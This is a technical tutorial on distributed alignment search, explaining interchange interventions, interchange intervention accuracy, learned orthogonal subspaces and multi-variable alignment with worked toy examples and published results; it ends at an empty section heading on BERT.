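# Distributed alignment search with rotations, and the case for linear subspaces

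## What has to be shown: a variable of an algorithm inside a network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a neural network works through the same intermediate steps as a human-readable algorithm. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced DAS in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* and tried it on two small reasoning tasks. More recent work applies it to larger language models, including Llama in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026).

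A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute every number in the chain, so, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out, the low-level causal facts are already known. We still lack a description of the mechanism that is both true and short enough to understand. An algorithm with a handful of named variables would be such a description if it were the right one. The network's correct answers cannot show that it is, because quite different algorithms can give the same answers.

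### The algorithm as a causal model

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four objects w, x, y, z, and the label is the truth value of (w = x) = (y = z). So (A, A, B, B) is True because both pairs match, (A, B, C, D) is True because neither does, and (A, B, C, C) is False because only the second does. Developmental and cognitive psychologists have long used the task to test relational reasoning. An obvious solution is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and then compare the two results.

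Written as a causal model, that solution has four input variables, two intermediate variables and an output. The intermediate variables are E₁, which is True when w = x, and E₂, which is True when y = z. Every variable has a set of possible values and a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from the variables with arrows pointing into it. The output's mechanism uses only E₁ and E₂. A causal model proposed as a guess about what a network does is called the high-level model, and the network is called the low-level model.

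Two other algorithms also solve the task perfectly. One computes only E₁ and leaves the rest to the final step. The other stores the first object, w, and does all the comparing at the end. Geiger and colleagues test both as rival guesses in their 2023 experiments. To tell the three algorithms apart, an experimenter has to interfere with the computation while it runs.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

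An intervention on a causal model fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding the variable's own mechanism, and recomputes everything downstream. In an interchange intervention, the chosen value is the one the variable takes on a second input, called the source. The input whose run the experimenter alters is called the base.

This example, which follows Geiger and colleagues (2025), uses only the algorithm, with shapes as the objects. The base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Its first pair matches and its second does not, so E₁ is True, E₂ is False and the output is False. The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), for which E₁ is False, E₂ is True and the output is also False. If the algorithm runs on the base with E₂ set to its value from the source, E₁ stays True, E₂ becomes True and the output becomes True.

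Neither input gives True by itself. If an experimenter copied the network's whole internal state from the source input, the network would produce the source's answer, False, and fail the test. It can pass only if the swap carries over the result of the second comparison and leaves the result of the first unchanged.

The same kind of swap can also distinguish between algorithms that agree on every ordinary input. If we keep the base, use (pentagon, square, triangle, triangle) as the source, and intervene on the first variable, E₁ becomes False in the algorithm with two comparisons. E₂ is already False, so the output flips to True. In the algorithm that stores only the first object, the output stays False because the swap replaces a pentagon with a pentagon.

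Some informative predictions are that the answer will not change. If the source's first pair also matches, but with different shapes from the base's, swapping E₁ should not change the base's answer. If the network's answer does change, the intervention has swapped something more than E₁.

The procedure for the network is the same, with activations in place of named values. (An activation is the number that a neuron, or unit of the network, takes on for a given input.) The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the relevant part of its internal state, then runs it on the base with that part overwritten by the recorded one, and reads off the answer. The experimenter doesn't need to know in advance which activations stand for True, because the recorded state comes from running the network on an actual input, and the algorithm gives the value of E₂ for that input.

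The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA: the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. Over N trials,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's output after swap } i = \text{algorithm's output after swap } i\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. On a True/False task with balanced labels, guessing already earns about 50%, which is worth remembering when a figure of 60% turns up. An IIA of 100% means that network and algorithm agreed on every intervention tried. Anything lower counts as approximate agreement, to a degree that the number measures.

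### Which part of the network to swap

All of this presupposes an alignment, which is a decision about where in the network E₁ and E₂ are. Formally, an alignment assigns disjoint sets of low-level variables to the high-level variables, leaves any others unassigned, and includes a function from the values of each set to the values of its high-level variable. The function is usually many-to-one, so many activation patterns count as "E₁ is True". Two models can agree under corresponding interventions even if no one has specified which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes the alignment as what supplies this correspondence.

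Early work on causal abstraction, the general theory of such correspondences, assigned each variable a set of neurons, with no neuron in two sets. This works for a network that Geiger and colleagues build by hand for hierarchical equality in the 2025 paper. The first four neurons of a hidden layer receive input only from the first pair, and the other four only from the second. If E₁ is aligned with the first four neurons and E₂ with the other four, every interchange intervention gives the correct output.

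Training does not guarantee such a tidy arrangement, and without one we have to search for the neurons that represent each variable. A layer of only 16 neurons allows 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) ways to assign each neuron to E₁, E₂ or neither, so the brute-force baseline in the 2023 paper tried only groups of adjacent neurons. Even a complete search could fail, because a variable may not correspond to any group of neurons. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) described networks in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Paul Smolensky, on whom Geiger and colleagues draw, proposed in the same year that such patterns become interpretable when one describes the network's state along axes other than the individual neurons.

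### A picture with two neurons

The 2023 paper has a toy network small enough to check with a pocket calculator. The task is logical "and": the inputs p and q are each 0 for False or 1 for True, and the answer should be True only if both are. The network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q,$$

and it answers True when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It gets all four inputs right. The high-level model has one variable that holds p, one that holds q, and an output that combines them.

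With (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, swapping the variable that holds p gives the algorithm True and True, so its output is True. In the network, the base state is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source state is (0.60, 1.28). Overwriting the first neuron with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False. Overwriting only the second gives −0.86, which is also False. Overwriting both gives True here, but it also copies q. From the base (False, False), it would therefore give True where the algorithm gives False, so no set of neurons corresponds to p.

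Each state is a vector of two numbers, so it can be plotted as a point in the plane, with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis. The states for the four inputs are the corners of a square with sides of length 1 and one corner at the origin, rotated 20 degrees counterclockwise. Changing p moves the point along one side of the square, and changing q moves it along a perpendicular side. The two variables are therefore perfectly separate in this network, but because both sides are at an angle to the axes, changing either variable changes the values of both neurons.

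A line through the origin along a side of the square is a one-dimensional subspace. In general a subspace is a flat set through the origin: a line, a plane, or the equivalent with more dimensions. Its dimension is written k, and that of the whole space, which is the number of neurons in the layer, is d. To project a point onto a subspace is to drop a perpendicular from the point and take the place where it lands. On a line, that place amounts to a single number, the distance from the origin with a plus or minus sign. Here, projecting onto the side that belongs to p gives

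$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2,$$

which comes to exactly p for every input (before rounding), and projecting onto the other side gives y₂ = −0.34 h₁ + 0.94 h₂, which comes to q.

The two lines of coefficients form an orthogonal matrix: its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by this matrix rotates the space about the origin, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Multiplying by its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, undoes the transformation.

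We can repeat the failed test in the new coordinates, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), which is (0.60, 1.28) when rotated back to the neurons' axes. The sum now exceeds the threshold by 0.08, so the network outputs True, as the algorithm does. The network also matches the algorithm on the other swaps. It had appeared not to implement the algorithm only because the earlier test used the neurons' axes.

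### Alignment maps and three hypotheses about encoding

The turn by 20 degrees is an example of an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment map as a bijection on a layer's activations, that is, an invertible function φ that maps each activation vector h to a vector φ(h) of the same size. Each high-level variable is assigned a block of the new coordinates, with some coordinates left over, and the sizes of the blocks and the remainder must add up to d. An interchange intervention then applies φ to the base and source activations, copies the chosen variable's block from source to base, applies φ⁻¹ to the result, and lets the network continue from there. The map has to be invertible because the later layers only work on activations in the original coordinates.

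The definition puts no limit on how complicated φ may be. Any choice of limit rests on an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues distinguish three such assumptions.

The privileged bases hypothesis is that individual neurons are the natural units. Under this hypothesis, the map is the identity, φ(h) = h, so the search is only over which neurons belong to which variable. The early alignments used this approach.

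Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, and a subspace lying along the neurons' axes is a special case. Sutter and colleagues pair this hypothesis with the map φ(h) = Rh, where R is an orthogonal matrix, as DAS does. Researchers call R a rotation, though the usual software allows any orthogonal matrix, including reflections. Sutter and colleagues note that this makes no difference to what the map can express. The hypothesis alone would also permit any invertible linear map, including one that stretches and shears. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines DAS with this more general map.

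The last is the non-linear representation hypothesis, that information may lie in curved or otherwise arbitrary regions of activation space. The map is then a neural network whose reversible design guarantees an exact inverse.

Each family of maps contains the one before it, at least if the non-linear maps are flexible enough. So a variable that can be found along the neurons' axes can also be found with a rotation, and a search that finds nothing may have failed only because the family was too small. This is an argument for always using the largest family. Most of the controversy about DAS is over whether doing so is wise and whether networks keep their variables in linear subspaces.

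### The order of the work

An experimenter first specifies the hypothesis, a causal model whose intermediate variables are specific enough to predict the result of a swap. The experimenter then chooses where in the network to look for those variables. In a simple feed-forward network, this location is a layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each token at every layer, so the location is a layer and a token. The remaining choices are the family of alignment maps, which for DAS is the orthogonal matrices, and the size k of the subspace for each variable, which the experimenter sets by hand in the original method.

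Training starts only then. Gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains networks, adjusts the map until swaps in the chosen coordinates give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. Researchers then check the result by measuring IIA on input pairs not used in training, running the same search for rival algorithms, and testing whether the network uses the subspace when no swaps are made.

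## Learning the rotation for one variable

In the two-neuron network for logical "and", we could work out the right rotation, 20 degrees, from the weights. In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance, and with thousands of neurons a single angle would not describe the rotation. So DAS has to find the right directions from the outcomes of swaps. This search is easier to follow if we first write the swap as one formula.

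### The swap as a formula

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used DAS to look for counters in small networks that have to reproduce a number of items. In the notation used here, their intervention is

$$h^{*} = R^{\top}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

R is the orthogonal matrix, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with k ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ones mark the rotated coordinates that come from the source, and the rest come from the base. Rᵀ then undoes the rotation.

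Only k rows of R do any work here. If we write those rows as the columns of a d × k matrix W, the formula becomes

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{base}} + W W^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so WᵀW = I. Reading the formula from right to left, we first subtract the base state from the source state. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives k numbers, the components of this difference along the k chosen directions. Multiplying by W turns those numbers back into a vector of d activations, which we add to the base state. The part of the base state perpendicular to the k directions does not change.

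For the variable p in the "and" network, k is 1 and W is the single column w = (0.94, 0.34). With base (0, 1), whose hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94), and source (1, 1), the hidden states differ by (0.94, 0.34). The component of this difference along w is 0.94² + 0.34² = 1.00, so the formula adds w to the base's hidden state. This gives (0.60, 1.28), the same state as the earlier rotated swap. Swapping the first neuron, which failed on this pair, uses the same formula with w = (1, 0).

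Copying the source's whole hidden state would also have worked for that pair. The source (1, 0) is a harder test because its own answer is False. Its hidden state is (0.94, 0.34), which differs from the base's by (1.28, −0.60). The component of this difference along w is 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60, which is again 1.00. The formula gives the same state as before, so the network answers True.

### Why only the subspace matters

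Suppose k is 2 or more and we replace W by WQ, where Q is any k × k orthogonal matrix. The new columns are different directions within the same subspace. In the formula,

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = W\,QQ^{\top}\,W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

so every swap comes out exactly as it did before. The matrix WWᵀ projects onto the subspace, and it is the same matrix whichever perpendicular axes we choose inside. It follows that an individual column of a learned W has no meaning of its own. Two training runs can end with completely different columns and still have found the same subspace.

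The formula does not use the d − k rows of R that are not in W, so a short researcher's note, *What is DAS doing?*, describes DAS as learning a low-rank projection instead of a rotation. In its example, a layer has four neurons and the variable occupies the second and third. With base (a, b, c, d) and source (e, f, g, h), both descriptions give (a, f, g, d).

The projection form also requires much less computation. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of how well interpretability methods can separate facts about the same entity, applies DAS to the language model Llama2-7B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers. A full rotation matrix for vectors of that size has about 16.8 million entries, whereas W with k = 8 has 32,768. *RAVEL* and *MIB* (2025), a more general benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, both learn only the k columns.

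### The same directions read and write

The formula uses Wᵀ to read the source and base states and W to write to the base, so the swap can change the base state only along the directions in which it measured the difference. If a network stored a variable along one direction while its later layers responded to another, no orthogonal matrix could read purely along the first and write purely along the second. A general linear map can do that, which is one reason to treat its results more carefully.

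The restriction also limits how far a swap can move the network's state. Projecting a vector onto a subspace never makes it longer, so the altered state is never farther from the base state than the source state is. The altered state can still be one that no ordinary input produces.

### All sixteen swaps in the "and" network

In a plane, every candidate direction has the form w = (cos θ, sin θ), so the search in the "and" network is over a single angle θ. The network has four possible inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, counting pairs of identical inputs. When the algorithm runs on the base with p taken from the source, it returns True only if the source's p and the base's q are both 1. The table gives the network's score for six of the pairs, where a score above zero means True. The swap should change the base's answer in the first four rows but not in the last two.

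| Base (p, q) | Source (p, q) | Algorithm after the swap | Score, first neuron swapped (0°) | Score, line for p swapped (20°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | True | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | True | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | False | −0.86 | −1.20 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | False | −0.52 | −1.20 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | True | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | False | −0.86 | −0.52 |

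The first neuron fails only on the pair in the top row, so its IIA over all 16 pairs is 15/16, or 94%. But a swap that did nothing would score 75%, because the algorithm's answer changes in only four of the 16 pairs. The first neuron gets three of those four right. So an IIA depends heavily on which pairs the experimenter counts.

The network agrees with the algorithm on all 16 pairs at 20 degrees, but also at every other angle between about 14 and 23 degrees, so a perfect IIA on this task doesn't determine the direction exactly. If we start at 0 degrees and turn to 5 or 10, the IIA stays at 94%, so we can't tell from it that we are turning the right way. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes a little whenever the angle changes a little.

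### The loss

Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the desired answer. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over N pairs of base bᵢ and source sᵢ, DAS looks for the W that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_{W}\big(y_i \mid b_i, s_i\big),$$

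where yᵢ is the algorithm's output on bᵢ with the variable set to its value on sᵢ, and P_W is the probability that the network gives to that output after the swap with W. Their definition allows any other differentiable measure of the distance between the two outputs.

The "and" network outputs a score o, which we can convert into a probability of True with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵒ). For the pair in the top row of the table, the probability is 0.43 at 0 degrees, 0.48 at 10 degrees and 0.52 at 20 degrees. The loss for that pair falls from 0.83 to 0.72 to 0.65. The network's answer changes only once, near 14 degrees, but the loss falls continuously from 0 degrees to that point.

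The loss is a stand-in for IIA, and the angle that minimizes the loss may not maximize IIA. In this example, the average loss over the 16 pairs is lowest near 10 degrees, where the top pair still fails with a score of −0.06. The network answers (1, 1) correctly by a margin of only 0.08, and at that scale, widening the margins on easy pairs reduces the loss more than getting the hard one right. If we multiply all the scores by ten, which changes none of the network's answers, the lowest loss moves to about 16 degrees and all 16 pairs succeed. Real networks usually have wider margins than this hand-made one, but it still makes sense to train on the loss and choose between results by IIA or a similar count of correct answers. Grant and colleagues, for instance, keep the version of the matrix that performs best on a separate set of validation pairs.

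### Training step by step

The experimenter first builds a counterfactual dataset, which is a set of swaps and the answer the algorithm predicts for each. Geiger's tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, stores the base, the sources, the algorithm's answer after the intervention and a code for the variable involved. The network is not used to produce these labels.

Each training step then performs a batch of these swaps on the network using the current W. After each swap, the network outputs a probability for each possible answer, and the loss is computed by comparing these probabilities with the label. If the network's answers are words or tokens and the algorithm's are True and False, the experimenter also needs a rule that translates one into the other.

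The software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to W by backpropagating through the later layers. The weights of those layers must stay frozen, because training that could also adjust them might build the algorithm into a network that had never used it.

In pseudocode, for one variable X at one place in the network:

```
given: frozen network N, algorithm A, variable X, location L, dimension k

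make the data:
    draw many pairs (base, source)
    label = output of A on base, with X set to its value on source
    split the pairs into training, validation and test sets

for each random seed:
    choose starting parameters t
    for each batch of training pairs:
        W      = orthogonal(t)            # d x k, perpendicular unit columns
        h_src  = activation of N at L on source
        h_base = activation of N at L on base
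        h_new  = h_base + W W^T (h_src - h_base)
        output = N on base, with h_new in place of h_base
        loss   = cross_entropy(output, label)
        t      = t - step_size * gradient of loss with respect to t
    compute IIA on the validation pairs

keep the W with the highest validation IIA
report its IIA on the test pairs
```

Wu's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction* gives short code for the swap itself in pyvene, a library for intervening on networks. The code uses the full rotation and gives the same result as the line for h_new above.

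### Keeping the matrix orthogonal

The pseudocode uses the function "orthogonal" because an ordinary gradient step changes each entry of W separately, after which the columns would no longer be perpendicular or have length 1. The formula depends on both properties. If a single column w doubled in length, the computed difference would double, and it would then be multiplied by a vector twice as long, so the base would move four times as far as it should. Without the constraint, training could improve the score by exaggerating differences.

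The usual solution is to let gradient descent adjust a set of unconstrained numbers and to build an orthogonal matrix from them at every step. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.orthogonal*, the function that Geiger and colleagues use, offers several ways of doing so. One takes a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and applies the matrix exponential. In two dimensions this is

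$$\exp\begin{pmatrix}0 & -t\\ t & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos t & -\sin t\\ \sin t & \cos t\end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by the angle t. Whatever value gradient descent gives to t, the result is orthogonal. PyTorch uses this construction by default for square matrices. For a tall matrix such as W, it multiplies together a series of mirror reflections, and the columns of the product are automatically perpendicular and of length 1.

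Neither route guarantees a rotation in the strict sense. Orthogonal matrices have determinant 1 or −1, and those with −1 include a reflection. Training typically starts from a random orthogonal matrix, whose determinant may have either sign. If training works on a full square matrix, the sign never changes, because the matrix changes gradually and its determinant cannot jump from one value to the other.

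The sign of R's determinant makes no difference to DAS. Negating one row of R turns a rotation into a reflection, or vice versa. If the row belongs to the chosen subspace, negating it replaces w with −w, and (−w)(−w)ᵀ equals wwᵀ. If the row lies outside the subspace, it doesn't appear in the formula. A strict rotation can therefore pick out any subspace that a reflection can, and both produce the same swaps.

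### Which pairs to train on

The experimenter has to decide how many of the pairs should change the network's answer. Too few is a problem in the "and" network, where three quarters of the swaps between randomly drawn inputs leave the answer unchanged, so a W that does nothing gets them right. Hierarchical equality is more convenient because changing E₁ always flips the output. Half of the swaps therefore change the answer if E₁ differs between source and base in half of the pairs. Geiger and colleagues also balance their data so that True and False labels are equally common.

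Training also needs pairs for which the swap should leave the answer unchanged. If every pair required a change to the source's answer, a W that copied the entire state could score perfectly. *RAVEL* measures both kinds of result, using prompts about attributes of an entity, such as the country or language of a city. The Cause score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the source's value for the attribute the experimenter meant to change. The Iso score is the share after which the network still gives the base's answer to questions about the other attributes. As the subspace grows, Cause generally rises and Iso falls.

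The original DAS loss in *RAVEL* rewards only Cause. With that loss, the average of the two scores was 56.5% on entities that did not appear in training, compared with 40.5% for copying the whole activation vector. Adding a second loss for the attributes that should stay the same raised the average to 60.1%. On unfamiliar prompt templates, the average rose from 57.3% to 65.6%. So W had carried extra information partly because the original training did not penalize it. Some extra information remained even with the second loss. For example, country and language still could not be fully separated.

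Leaving out questions that the network cannot answer also helps. If it gets the base or source input wrong even without a swap, a failed swap may have nothing to do with W. *Arithmetic in the Wild* therefore draws its pairs only from prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly. The resulting IIA covers only those prompts and doesn't show what the network does when it makes mistakes.

It is less clear how carefully the experimenter has to match each source to its base. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) distinguishes a counterfactual dataset's selected pairing of prompts from the correct answer it provides for each pair. In its experiments, the selected pairing alone helped little. A new method that uses neither an executable algorithm nor selected pairs also performed about as well as DAS with the same data and training budget. That result concerns how well a subspace can be trained.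 Pairs on which rival algorithms disagree are still the informative ones for testing.

### Dimension and starting point

In original DAS the experimenter also sets k by hand, while Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns it along with the rotation. A variable with only two values in the algorithm can take up more than one dimension in the network. In a trained hierarchical equality network with 16 neurons per layer, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 85% for E₁ alone with one dimension, and 90% with eight. One dimension still seems natural for a binary variable, because two values need only two separate places on a line. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses k = 1 for its binary variables.

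Their larger network, with 32 neurons per layer, gave a clearer result. A 16-dimensional subspace of the first hidden layer reached 99% accuracy for E₁, whereas the best group of adjacent neurons reached 64%. The same search for a variable holding the first object, w, reached 49%, no better than guessing. So in this network, gradient descent did not find a matching subspace for every variable the experimenters tested. These accuracies were measured on the training pairs, though, and each is the best of three runs.

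Geiger and colleagues made several runs because the starting matrix affects where gradient descent ends up. The formula suggests one reason. Take k = 1, and suppose that the network's score responds to small changes in the activations in proportion to a vector g, while Δ stands for the difference between source and base. The swap then changes the score by

$$(g\cdot w)(w\cdot\Delta),$$

and the slope of this expression with respect to w is

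$$g\,(w\cdot\Delta) + \Delta\,(g\cdot w).$$

If w is perpendicular to both g and Δ, the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. A run that starts from a random w therefore begins close to a point where the slope is zero. In a real network, where g differs between inputs, the run may also move towards a poor solution.

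*Arithmetic in the Wild* chooses the initial W to make training more stable. It takes the principal components of the training activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, and keeps enough of them to account for at least 90% of the variance. The initial W lies within the space these components span. Sources and bases differ substantially in that space, so w · Δ is less likely to start near zero. This initially favors directions with large variation, but training can still move W away from them.

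The remaining settings vary widely between studies. Geiger and colleagues trained each hierarchical equality alignment on 640,000 pairs, in batches of 6,400 with a learning rate of 0.001, and a run took less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. Grant and colleagues used 10,000 pairs and batches of 512. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used 3,584 pairs and batches of 16, with a learning rate of 0.0001 selected in trial runs on weekday problems and kept for the other tasks. There is no reason to expect the same settings to work for every network, and a low IIA may just mean that training went badly. Running several seeds is an easy way to check for this.

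### Pairs not used in training

Even with a frozen network, W has thousands of adjustable numbers and can fit peculiarities of the training pairs, so IIA should be measured on new pairs. Choosing the best seed or learning rate requires another set, because the best run's IIA will be slightly too high on the pairs used to choose it. The pseudocode therefore has three sets of pairs, one for training W, one for choosing among runs, and one for measuring the final IIA.

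*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure to search for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. For each of two versions of a language model, it trains Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, compares three seeds on another 256 and tests the selected result on 64 more. The inputs in each pair differ in the carry that enters one column, and the correct answer after the swap differs from the original in exactly one digit. The network produced that exact answer for one of the 64 test pairs (1.6%) in one version and eight (12.5%) in the other. The whole number had to be right, so guessing between two labels is not a fair baseline. The search also did badly on the pairs used to choose the seed (3.1% and 9.4%), so overfitting to those pairs cannot explain the failure.

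If the experimenter draws pairs at random and sets some aside for testing, most of the same words or objects will appear in both sets, and W may work only for those. *RAVEL* therefore sets aside whole entities, such as cities. In the early layers of Llama2-7B, the subspaces that DAS learned with the second loss failed on entities it had not trained on. From about layer 8 onwards, the same procedure found subspaces that worked fairly well on these entities.

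## Aligning several variables at once

The natural algorithm for hierarchical equality has two intermediate variables, E₁ and E₂. An experimenter could search for them one at a time, but the two searches might find overlapping subspaces. Swapping E₁ would then also change part of the subspace assigned to E₂. The original version of DAS avoids this by aligning all the variables with a single rotation.

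### One rotation, several blocks

As in any alignment map, each variable gets its own block of the rotated coordinates, and no swap touches the remainder. The counting networks of Grant and colleagues are a simple case. Each network sees a number of demonstration tokens and then has to produce the same number of response tokens. One algorithm for the task has two variables: a count, which goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response token, and a phase, which records whether the demonstration is over. The rotated state is then

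$$Rh = \begin{bmatrix} z_{\text{count}} \\ z_{\text{phase}} \\ z_{\text{extra}} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad k_{\text{count}} + k_{\text{phase}} + k_{\text{extra}} = d.$$

Suppose the base is in the response phase with three tokens left, and the source has just reached its fifth demonstration token. If the swap replaces only the count, the network should produce five more tokens and stop. If the count block also contained the phase, the swap would put the network back into the demonstration phase and the prediction would fail.

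Let W_j be the matrix whose columns are the rows of R that belong to variable j. All these columns come from one orthogonal matrix, so each column in one block is perpendicular to each column in any other block. In symbols, WᵢᵀWⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are different. Swapping variable j adds some vector Wⱼa to the base state, and the coordinates of variable i afterwards are

$$W_i^{\top}(h_{\text{base}} + W_j a) = W_i^{\top} h_{\text{base}},$$

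the same as before. A swap of one variable therefore never alters another variable's coordinates. This is true of any orthogonal matrix, including a random one. Whether the later layers use each block as the algorithm uses the corresponding variable is a separate matter, and training has to find blocks for which they do.

### Swaps with several sources

Two variables can take their values from two different sources in the same run. With m variables and a source for each, the altered state is

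$$h^{*} = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_j W_j^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source } j} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

To swap only some of the variables, we leave out the other terms. Since the blocks are perpendicular, we can apply the swaps in any order.

The two-neuron network for logical "and" has one direction for p, (0.94, 0.34), and one for q, (−0.34, 0.94). Take (0, 0) as the base, (1, 0) as the source for p and (0, 1) as the source for q. The network outputs False on all three inputs. The base's hidden state is (0, 0). Swapping in p from its source adds the direction for p, and swapping in q adds the direction for q. The result is (0.60, 1.28), the network's hidden state for the input (1, 1). Its score is 0.08, so the output is True, as the algorithm predicts. Either swap alone would leave the output False. The remainder is empty in this network because the two directions span both dimensions.

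Geiger and colleagues build their training data by choosing at random between swapping one variable from one source and swapping both variables from two sources. The labels and the loss work as they do for a single variable, but each training step adjusts every block at once because they all belong to the same matrix R.

Single and double swaps catch different mistakes. When only E₁ changes, E₂ should still come from the base, so the answer will often be wrong if the block for E₁ also carries some of E₂. When both change, the algorithm's answer depends only on the two sources, but the network still has the base's remainder. If the remainder helps determine the answer, some double swaps will fail.

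With N possible inputs, there are N² ways to choose a base and one source, and N³ ways to choose a base and two sources. For the "and" network, which has four possible inputs, the number of combinations rises from 16 to 64. Testing every combination is impractical for larger tasks, so experimenters test a sample.

### What the blocks presuppose

The blocks share the layer's dimensions, so a larger block for one variable leaves fewer dimensions for the others. A layer of 16 neurons can hold two eight-dimensional blocks, for example, or sixteen one-dimensional blocks.

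The algorithm must also allow each variable to change while the others stay the same. E₁ and E₂ meet this condition, since the first pair can match or differ whether or not the second pair matches. Many facts about the world that a language model represents do not meet it. For example, a city's country cannot change without changing other facts about the city.

Finally, the network has to store the variables along perpendicular directions, or at least along directions that a rotation can separate. Suppose a two-neuron network has the hidden state pu + qv, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87). These directions are 60 degrees apart. To measure p without measuring any of q, we need a direction perpendicular to v, such as w = (0.87, −0.5). Now suppose the base has p = 0 and q = 1, the source has p = 1 and q = 1, and we swap along w. The new state is (1.25, 0.43), which equals u + 0.5v. The swap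 correctly sets p to 1, but it also reduces q from 1 to 0.5. Swapping along u instead would change p without changing q, but it would measure some of q as though it were p. A general linear map can separate p and q here, but no rotation can. A network has more room to keep variables perpendicular in a layer with many more dimensions than variables, but nothing forces it to do so.

### Both relations in hierarchical equality

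The first full test of joint alignment was on hierarchical equality. Geiger and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with three hidden layers that set negative values to zero. Every object was a random vector, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on vectors not seen in training. They then used DAS to search one layer at a time for E₁ and E₂ together. The table gives the IIA for each setting.

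| Neurons per layer | Dimensions for each variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Closest neuron alignment | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

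The last two rows are baselines that use individual neurons. The brute-force search again covers only groups of adjacent neurons. The closest neuron alignment starts from the best rotation DAS learned and replaces each rotated direction with a single neuron, always matching the pair with the largest remaining entry in the matrix. It scores higher than the brute-force search in layer 1 (0.73 against 0.60), so the brute-force search missed better groups of neurons. The best possible choice of neurons might therefore score higher than either baseline, but the gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is wide.

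As with the results for E₁ alone, each figure is the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Using the same pairs for training and measurement matters little, because the rotation matrix for 16 neurons has only 256 entries, far too few to memorize 640,000 pairs. Training the rotation is also unlikely to have produced the result by itself, since a control with untrained networks of this size stayed at chance.

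In the perfect case, the two blocks of eight dimensions fill the whole layer, so a double swap builds a state entirely from the two sources, half from each, and the network still gives the predicted answer. With one dimension per variable, the swaps use only two of the layer's 16 dimensions, and 88% of them give the predicted answer. The other 12% may fail because the network spreads each relation over more directions, or only because training found slightly wrong directions.

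By layer 2 the IIA has fallen to 0.57, and in layer 3 it is at chance, most likely because the network has combined the two relations by then. Once it has computed whether they agree, it can produce the right answer without representing E₁ and E₂ separately. This explanation is consistent with the scores but not confirmed by them, because none of the three algorithms in the experiment has an intermediate variable for the combined result. The scores do show that an alignment is specific to a layer, since the same network implements the algorithm almost perfectly in one layer and hardly at all in another.

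### Negation and word meaning in BERT

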